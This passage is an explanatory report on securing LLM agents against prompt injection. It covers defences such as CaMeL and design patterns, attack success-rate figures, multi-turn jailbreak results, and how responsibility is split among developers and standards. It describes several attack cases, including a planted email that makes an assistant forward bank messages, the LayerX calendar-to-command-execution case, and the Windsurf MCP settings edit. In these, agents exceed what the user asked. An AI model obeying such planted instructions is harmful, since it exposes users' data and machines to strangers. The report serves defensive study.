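CaMeL lowered the success rate more on a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, than in the original test. The average drop was 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The repair lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Fixed programs work less well when an agent would normally look at a result before deciding what to do next. If stronger models write better programs, as seems likely from these figures, the loss should shrink, but a builder shouldn't count on losing only seven points.

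The drawbacks are greater still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model had to prepare for cookie banners, failed clicks and other surprises before it had seen anything. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo, and the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The design also allows an attack the paper calls branch steering, in which an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner gets the agent to click on it because the program already includes clicking on cookie banners. A policy can't easily forbid this, because a click, unlike "send an email", has no fixed meaning.

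Another limitation of CaMeL is that it checks each call only when it is about to happen. Nikolaou and colleagues extend it to check the whole program before any tool runs, against rules such as "never message an untrusted recipient". If the check finds a path that breaks a rule, the planning model gets that path as feedback and can try again. The check handles loops conservatively, so it can reject safe programs.

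A developer who can't rebuild an agent around CaMeL can put a rule checker such as Progent in front of its tools. Progent needs no changes inside the agent, and its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When the experiment was repeated with a small open-weight model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues, who ran the repeat, describe this as one data point on a weak model, and warn that researchers have tested most defences of this type only against fixed collections of attacks. Still, an attacker has to achieve their goal with calls that the rules permit, which is probably harder than getting text past a detector.

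### Six design patterns

CaMeL is an example of the fifth of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. All six restrict what an agent can do so that, once it has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger an action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What the builder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any action the developer didn't foresee, and any answer based on the results |
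| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Changing course in response to the data |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | Free-text findings, and reasoning across documents |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads the outside text | A planner that understands what the text says |
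| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which ordinary code runs | Tasks whose steps nobody can write down in advance |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Replies that depend on how the user put the question |

Marvin could combine several of these. To sort the night's mail, it could use map-reduce, with a separate model marking each email as urgent or not. A stranger could still get his own email marked urgent, but he could do that anyway by writing an urgent email. For requests to send something, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan would rarely limit an email assistant, because the user's request usually determines the steps. But if the plan or program has no data policies, an attacker can still manipulate the contents of a message. In their example, a hidden instruction in an email makes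 the assistant include private information in its reply, in characters the user can't see.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. A builder who wants such guarantees therefore has to restrict what the agent can do.

### Sandboxes and confirmation

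A sandbox limits the files and network connections that a program can reach. It is essential wherever a model writes code that the application runs, as in Vanna, but an attacker can still use anything the sandbox permits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries a database, where sandboxing the agent's Python code protects the server but the code can still reveal private records in the chart it draws. A sandbox would protect Marvin even less, because forwarding mail requires only the mail connection that Marvin needs for its normal work.

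Asking the owner to confirm each message would have stopped the forwarding if the owner had read the request. The application's code has to write that request using the actual address and text, since a compromised model could produce a false description. Even then, the code can guarantee only that no message is sent without a click. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect tired users to approve unsafe actions, and note that reviewing a message is much harder on a voice assistant than on a screen. Even a careful reader can miss hidden characters.

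Asking the owner to confirm an action works best when it is rare. If Marvin asks only when a message would go to a new address, the owner has a reason to stop and look. The owner would learn to click without reading if Marvin asked before every mailbox search.

### Marking, training and filtering

The remaining defences try to make the model follow fewer planted instructions. Marking, the easiest to add, wraps outside text in tags or encodes it so that the model can more easily distinguish it from the developer's instructions. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting. David C accepts that such techniques make injection harder, but they work only to the extent that the model responds to the marks.

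Model developers can also train a model to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over tool output. Such training probably accounts for much of the recent improvement in test results, but more of it doesn't always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more collected attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of one attack repeated, so its size is a poor measure of how many kinds of attack a model has learned to resist.

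Detection filters check text for injections before it reaches the model, or check the output for signs of one. A filter that blocks known phrases fails as soon as an attacker rephrases the instruction, as David C warns. Filters that are themselves models do better. But according to Narisetty and colleagues, attackers who knew which defence they faced have beaten most of twelve published defences, including filters, more than 90% of the time, so vendors who promise to stop prompt injection are promising too much.

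A filter can still be worth using if the builder treats it as a way to reduce the number of incidents. Logging also helps reduce them. An attacker usually has to refine an attack, and David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, which may expose the early attempts. If the application refuses a forwarding request that Marvin's owner never made, it should alert the developer.

### Measured injection rates

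Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares several companies' models on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the results. VentureBeat's figures for browser agents come from Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8.

| Model and setting | Safeguards around the model | Attempts | Successful attacks |
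|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | None mentioned | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark, Gray Swan benchmark | None mentioned | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | None mentioned | 1 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | None mentioned | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser agent | Off | 1 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser agent | On | 1 | 0.5% |

Anthropic published the comparison with its rivals, so independent replication would be useful. The two rows for Opus 4.8 are more useful to a builder because they show how much of a product's resistance can come from the software around the model. A developer who uses the same model without those safeguards can't assume they will get the lower rate.

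The setting matters as much as the model, which a builder couldn't learn from a single injection rate for the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment with no extra safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers got through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

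The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios using Anthropic's own browser software. That is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers also look for a scenario that works instead of choosing one at random.

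OpenAI instead reports robustness, where a higher number is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes that score to an OpenAI report of 7 October. The score implies that 2.87% of indirect injections succeeded. Cross's article is a secondary source, and the score can't be compared with Gray Swan's without the number of attempts. VentureBeat criticised OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5 because the tests covered only known attacks, and only on connectors to other services.

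These rates measure how often attacks succeed when tried, not how often people try them. In August 2026, OWASP still ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models, although incidents had been few, according to the headline of *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026).

### Why one per cent is not a boundary

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. The arithmetic supports that. If attempts are independent, a hundred emails at 1% give the stranger a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one success, by the same formula that gave 88% for twenty emails at 10%. His chance passes 50% at the 69th email, and sending that many costs almost nothing.

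However, attempts usually aren't independent. The table compares the formula with measured results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures are for the graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
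| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates in every row, and the error grows with the number of attempts. One reason is that an average can combine very different cases. Suppose one assistant in a hundred obeys every planted email and the other 99 obey none. The average success rate is 1%, but sending a hundred emails to a randomly chosen assistant still has only a 1% chance of success. Similar attempts also tend to fail together, as one would expect if attack collections are as repetitive as Zorz reports.

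Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure will do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so the formula gives too low a figure. If an attacker writes to many people, the expected number of victims for a given number of targets depends only on the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent.

So the 63% is an illustration, not a forecast for any product. The developer would still have a problem if the true figure were 20%, because the owner was relying on the bank's messages staying private. If code limits forwarding to saved contacts, every attempt to forward a message to another address fails, however many emails the stranger sends. The developer then has to worry about bugs in that code, which she can fix.

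### When the user is the attacker

Most of these defences do little against a jailbreak, because they protect a user from other people's text. Under the privilege-dropping rule, a model that reads only the user's words keeps all of the user's privileges. CaMeL builds its program from the user's request, which it treats as trusted. With a confirmation box, the person approving the action is the one who wants the forbidden result. If that result is an explanation of how to make a drug, the harm is in the text itself, so the code has no tool call to check.

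Permissions still protect other people when a user jailbreaks an assistant. The assistant can't open another customer's account if the account system checks who is logged in. Developers mainly have training and filters to stop it from producing forbidden text, and the attacker can keep trying to get past them in the same conversation.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes how Cisco's researchers measured how much persistence helps an attacker. They tested 15 closed models from five companies with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over longer conversations. The success rates of the longer attacks ranged from about 8% to 88%. Single prompts succeeded at rates in the low single digits against GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's models, but longer attacks succeeded nearly 25% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 11%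 to 16% of the time against Anthropic's models. The three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than single prompts, so a builder can't estimate one rate from the other. Turning on reasoning mode roughly halved the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast, the worst performer. Several of these models have since been replaced, but a builder choosing among the newer ones should still ask for results from whole conversations.

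Two of the six patterns do restrain a hostile user, by restricting what the model can say. A shop's chatbot that can only select from prepared answers can't produce a drug recipe. Context minimisation helps when the chatbot has to write its own reply. If the application turns the customer's message into a database query and then deletes the message, an instruction to offer a huge discount is no longer in the model's context when it writes the quote. Neither pattern would suit the children's homework helper, which has to answer questions its developer didn't anticipate, in words nobody has checked beforehand.

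## Assigning responsibility for the defence

Marvin's developer had to limit what a stranger's email can do because everyone else had a reason to pass the report on. The library's maintainers had a good reason, since no patch to their code would have kept the mail private. But people who aren't to blame for one failure may still be the ones who should prevent the next, just as car makers fit seat belts even though they don't cause most crashes.

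Five parties could have done something about the forwarded mail: the company that trained the model, the maintainers of the library, the provider of the mail tool, Marvin's developer, and whoever gave Marvin permission to use the mailbox. Three questions help compare them. Can the party change the cause of the failure? Does it know how people use the product, and with what data? Would prevention cost it more or less than it would the others?

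### Five parties and what each could do

The argument for making the model's developer responsible is that only the developer can change the weights that led the model to follow the stranger's instruction. A better-trained model also protects every product built on it, including those whose builders have never heard of prompt injection, and the developer can spread the cost across all its customers. However, the developer can't guarantee that the training will work. It also can't see the deployment well enough to set limits, since the tool call that harmed Marvin's owner would have been correct if the owner had asked for it. It is fair to expect the developer to keep training against reported attacks and to publish success rates for settings like those its customers use.

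Library maintainers set the defaults, and a default reaches people who never read the documentation. Writing for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, Lai and Spring argue in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is a type of software and should be secure out of the box, with little or no configuration or extra cost. This is a strong argument for a tokeniser that blocks forged control tokens by default. It doesn't apply to the email that Marvin obeyed, because no default in a library makes a model ignore instructions in plain English. Lai and Spring also write about manufacturers and their customers, so their argument fits a company selling a product better than the volunteers who maintain llama.cpp.

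The provider of the mail tool decides which permissions to offer for sending mail. If one of them allows sending only to saved contacts, Marvin's developer can choose it in a minute. If the only permission is to send anything to anyone, she has to build the limit herself. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a similarly broad permission. A user of the GitHub server for MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, gives the tools blanket access to act on the user's behalf, so a malicious or compromised tool could read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. The provider can't change the model and doesn't know what else is in the prompt, but it can offer narrow permissions once, with little effort, for everybody who uses the tool.

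Marvin's developer, not anyone upstream, chose to give one model access to the bank's messages, a stranger's text and a forwarding tool. She can't remove the cause, but she can prevent most of the consequences with a little ordinary code, and she knows which of Marvin's features that code would impair. However, relying on developers means that thousands of them have to get this right, many working alone. Libraries and tool providers can't make the safe choice for them, but this is a reason to make it easy.

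The last candidate is whoever grants the permissions. If a company runs Marvin for its staff, the company is the operator and knows which mailboxes hold secrets. David C wants the people who own such a risk to understand that no product or appliance will remove it and that they will have to keep managing it. An owner at home is in a weaker position. The owner loses little by refusing a permission, but can't see white text on a white background and may not be told when a tool changes. The NSA warns that an MCP server that a user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without another request for approval.

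### A division of work for Marvin

The table divides the work for the version of Marvin that reads new mail every morning and can send messages unattended.

| Party | Prevention | Limitation | Detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to treat tool output as information | Nothing it can guarantee | Test each new version against reported attacks | Add the stranger's email to the training examples |
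| Library maintainers | Stop message text from becoming control tokens | Leave risky features off by default | Let applications record what reached the model | Patch flaws in their own code |
| Mail-tool provider | Describe exactly what each tool does | Offer read-only and saved-contacts permissions | Keep a record of every message sent | Fix missing checks in the tool |
| Marvin's developer | Keep strangers' text and the bank's messages in separate prompts | Allow forwarding only to saved contacts | Log tool calls and investigate refused ones | Change the design and tell the owners |
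| Operator, if there is one | Keep Marvin away from the most sensitive mailboxes | Grant the narrowest permissions that work | Watch the logs for unusual messages | Suspend Marvin and tell the people affected |
| Owner | Nothing reliable | Refuse permissions that Marvin doesn't need | Report messages they didn't send | Change any exposed passwords |

The developer's limit on forwarding is the most important entry, because it works regardless of what the model does and she can set it without waiting for anyone else. The mail-tool provider could enforce the same limit, but it doesn't know whether Marvin's users need to write to new people.

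Whether an operator's controls can stop a leak depends on how the data leaves. The NSA recommends a proxy that lets tools connect only to listed addresses. That could stop a leak through an image address, but it wouldn't have stopped Marvin's leak, because the bank's messages went out through the mail service Marvin was supposed to use.

The owner can do almost nothing to prevent an attack, even though a vendor's advice to "be careful" usually places the burden of prevention on the owner. An owner might notice an odd message in the sent folder, but only after it has gone out.

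### When everyone can point to someone else

Dividing responsibility this way lets each party do its own part badly and blame the next. The exclusions they could cite already exist. The library's policy excludes model behaviour, and so does the policy of Open WebUI, an application. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a tool that connects models to Vault, a store for passwords and keys. Its threat model excludes the "inherent vulnerabilities" of the underlying model. The model's developer can say that it never promised perfect resistance.

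Each of these exclusions is reasonable on its own, but together they leave a gap when each party assumes another is providing the defence. Mohiuddin describes this gap in an Internet-Draft, a proposal that has no standing as an internet standard. The application that hosts a model relies on the MCP server to limit what the server's tools can do. The server relies on the application to check the values it sends, even though they come from a model that planted text may have influenced. According to the draft, both assumptions often fail in practice.

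The objection is a good one against any scheme that gives every party an equal share, but it is weaker if one party owns whatever the others have excluded. The natural choice is the party that combines private data, untrusted text and tools in one product. It can hand part of the work to a supplier, but only if the supplier has accepted it. If Marvin's developer reads in a library's policy that model behaviour is out of scope, she knows that this work is hers. The work is left undone if one party excludes it and the next party isn't told.

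This rule is easy to apply to Marvin, which one developer designed. It is harder to apply when users assemble their own assistants from connectors, because the vendor can say that the user combined them. In that case, the maker of the program that brings the connectors together is the better party to hold responsible. The program handles every tool call and can detect that one connector reads strangers' text while another runs commands. The user may have picked both connectors without considering them together.

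### The calendar entry that ran a program

Anthropic's Claude Desktop is a program of this kind. Its users can install extensions, which are MCP servers from Anthropic's marketplace that run without a sandbox and with the user's full privileges. On 9 February 2026, the browser-security company LayerX published an attack that went from one extension to another.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and take care of them. One event contained instructions, in plain view, to download some code and run it. Claude read the event through a calendar connector and passed the job to Desktop Commander, an extension that can run programs on the computer. The user saw no request for confirmation. LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10 and argued that calendar data should never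 reach such a tool unless the user has given explicit, informed consent at least once.

Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, saying it "falls outside our current threat model," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company described the MCP integration as a local development tool whose users choose the servers and grant the permissions. A spokesperson added that the attack works only on someone who has intentionally installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. The company said users should be as careful with MCP servers as with any third-party software.

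The two sides disagree more about what the user agreed to than about the facts. A user who tells Desktop Commander to run without prompts has given a kind of consent, and LayerX asks for it only once. But that user probably expects the tool to carry out their own requests, so it is hard to justify treating the setting as permission for anybody who can get text into the calendar. Comparing extensions with third-party software doesn't settle this either, because both extensions did what their makers intended and the danger came from combining them.

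Anthropic trained the model, makes the desktop program and runs the marketplace, so the user is the only other party that could be responsible. Anthropic does better than the user on all three questions. It controls the code that passed the calendar text to the command tool, and that code can check which extensions are installed. Anthropic could keep the no-prompt setting but suspend it once a conversation contains text that outsiders can write. Some users would find the extra prompts annoying, but that is a much smaller problem than a stranger running programs on their computers.

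LayerX exaggerates when it calls the attack "zero-click", because the user has to ask about the calendar first. Roy Paz, the researcher behind the report, made a stronger argument when he told Infosecurity Magazine that AI needs a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures which layer.

### A launch command in the Model Context Protocol

The second dispute concerns code that other developers build on. MCP lets an application start a tool server on the same computer and communicate with it through the standard input and output channels, a method called STDIO. To start the server, Anthropic's development kits for MCP run a command that the application supplies. If the command doesn't start a server, the kit returns an error, but only after running the command.

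In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw in the design of MCP. Many products let people edit the settings that supply the command, so an outsider who can change those settings can run programs on the machine. The company made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects. It argued that Anthropic could have made these unnecessary by changing the kits once, for example to allow only approved commands.

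Anthropic refused and called the behaviour "expected". According to OX Security, Anthropic regarded STDIO as a secure default and said that developers are responsible for checking what they pass to it. Anthropic did not object to publication. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* also reports the refusal, and notes that Anthropic had donated MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation the previous December. More than one party could therefore have changed the protocol.

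Most of the cases in the report involve no prompt injection. The clearest exception is an attack on Windsurf, a programming environment with an AI agent (CVE-2026-30615). The user visits a malicious website and copies what looks like a harmless prompt. When Windsurf fetches the same site, it gets different text, which includes an instruction to add a server to its MCP settings. The agent edits the settings file without showing the user what will change. Windsurf then starts the new "server", which runs the attacker's command.

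Anthropic's argument that the kits contain no vulnerability is the stronger one. The kits run the command that a developer gives them, as documented, so the vulnerability report fails the restored-guarantee test. The developer of each product knows whether outsiders can edit its settings, and the kits' maintainers don't. The MCP project's security policy takes a similar position on local servers. The kit doesn't protect an application from a malicious server that the application has started, or the server from the application, and anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation.

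That doesn't make the default a good one. OX Security is right that changing the kits once would take less work than making 30 separate repairs, if the change worked. It suggested letting users choose only from commands that the developer had set up in advance, or requiring developers to set a parameter with "unsafe" in its name. The first option would protect a product whose users need only a few known servers. The second is weaker because, in the company's own example, the parameter is set for an ordinary launch of the developer's program, and developers soon copy a warning without reading it when they need it for ordinary work.

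Approving commands by name isn't enough either. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters from the input. OX Security bypassed these checks in one step by using a feature of an allowed command to run another command. OX Security presents this as proof that the kits need a new design, but the same trick might defeat a list of approved commands inside the kits. Only a list that specifies the whole command, including its options, would clearly prevent it.

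It is not clear that either change to the kits would have protected Windsurf's users. Programmers expect to add their own servers, so Windsurf's developers would probably have set the unsafe parameter to allow it. Only those developers could have blocked the attack more directly, by stopping the agent from editing its own settings until the user had seen the change.

The outcome partly supports the objection that nobody owns the problem. When OX Security published its table of ten products, three had patches, one had only a warning, and six, including Windsurf, had no fix listed. LangFlow, which isn't in the table, took from 11 January to 18 March to acknowledge the report it received. An upstream refusal is easier to defend when downstream developers act on it, and several of these hadn't.

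Someone could at least make sure that such reports reach an owner. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, its Security Interest Group now checks incoming threats and passes valid ones to the group responsible for that part of the protocol. The project's policy also requires maintainers who receive a report about one software development kit to find out whether the others share the flaw. These rules help inside the project, but nobody has the same job for the products built on MCP.

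### Standards and official guidance

The most detailed public division of these duties is in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and assigns most of them to "Developers" or "System Operators". ETSI first published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. That December, ETSI replaced the specification with a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt.

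Several requirements would have helped Marvin's owner. Developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risk of those permissions. They must also retest a released model before using it, so Marvin's developer couldn't rely only on the model company's figures. Operators must log what the system and its users do. If human oversight is one of the safeguards, developers or operators must support it with technical measures, so an untested confirmation box on its own would not be enough.

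The standard also addresses the objection about passing the problem on. It requires developers to tell operators about any threat they find but can't resolve, and operators to tell end users. An exclusion therefore comes with a duty to inform the next party. But ETSI only recommends explaining the possible impact and what people can do about it, and helping users after an incident.

The roles fit Marvin imperfectly. ETSI defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system, so both the company that trained the model and the woman who built Marvin are developers. They can therefore disagree about which of them is responsible for a duty assigned to "Developers". If she also hosts Marvin, she is a system operator too, which at least makes her responsible for informing the owner. The owner, as an end user, has hardly any duties beyond protecting sensitive data.

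The ETSI standard gives library maintainers no role of their own. Their code looks most like an "external component", whose users must assess its risks. ETSI says some of the developers' duties are less applicable to systems with open-source models, but leaves the details to a separate guide. The standard gives prompt injection little attention by name. Its introduction mentions the indirect form, but the list of attacks to consider in threat modelling names data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about training data.

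The word "shall" in the standard binds only those who have to follow the standard, for instance because a contract requires it. Adoption as a national standard doesn't make the document law, and EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the entry in Estonia's national catalogue, lists no related directive or regulation.

On 1 May 2026, government agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK also published a joint guide to AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian copy, ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), treats prompt injection as a vulnerability that agents inherit from their underlying language model. MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption* reports that the guide is for developers, vendors and operators. The guide lists reduced accountability among the risks and recommends starting with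 low-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

American advice gives responsibility to both manufacturers and adopters. Lai and Spring want manufacturers to deliver secure products, so that customers have little to configure. The NSA tells organisations that adopt MCP to add sandboxes, logs and checks themselves, because its security depends more on careful implementation than on the protocol's guarantees. The two positions are compatible if the first is a goal and the second is advice for the meantime. A vendor shouldn't cite the NSA's advice as proof that security is the customer's job, since the same guide calls for clearer protocol specifications.

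### Binding duties in the European Union

Beyond guidance, two EU laws impose legal duties. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software that businesses supply in the EU and places most of its duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets the finished product under their own name. If Marvin's developer sells Marvin as an app, she is the manufacturer. She has to assess its security risks, design it to limit the effects of an incident, and handle vulnerabilities for as long as she supports it. She also has to take due care over the components she builds in, including free ones, and tell their maintainers if she finds a vulnerability in them. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

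The Act defines a vulnerability to include a "susceptibility" that a cyber threat can exploit. A regulator could count an assistant's openness to planted instructions as one, even where the CVE Program would assign no ID. On that reading, Marvin's developer couldn't dismiss the forwarded mail as normal model behaviour. Her technical duties under the Act would still depend on the product's risks, and they wouldn't require a perfect model.

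Open-source maintainers have much lighter duties. People who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for have no duties under the Act. An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use, such as a foundation, can count as a "steward". A steward must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine it for breaking the Act. A company that makes money from its own open-source library may still be a manufacturer. The Act therefore puts the main duties on whoever sells the finished product, which fits the division of work for Marvin fairly well.

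The AI Act, also from 2024, distinguishes providers, who put AI systems on the market, from deployers, who use them in their work. ETSI notes that those it calls developers can be providers, and that those it calls operators can be deployers, or providers if they change the system. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, but that duty doesn't apply yet. It will matter to a recruiter whose system scores CVs, because the Act classes such systems as high-risk, though a personal mail assistant probably isn't high-risk.

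Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, including testing the models against attacks and protecting them from intruders. Publishing the weights openly doesn't exempt these companies, though it frees developers of less capable models from some paperwork. Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't have to sign the written agreements that the Act requires from other suppliers to high-risk systems. Marvin's owner, who uses it privately, isn't a deployer and has no duties under the Act.
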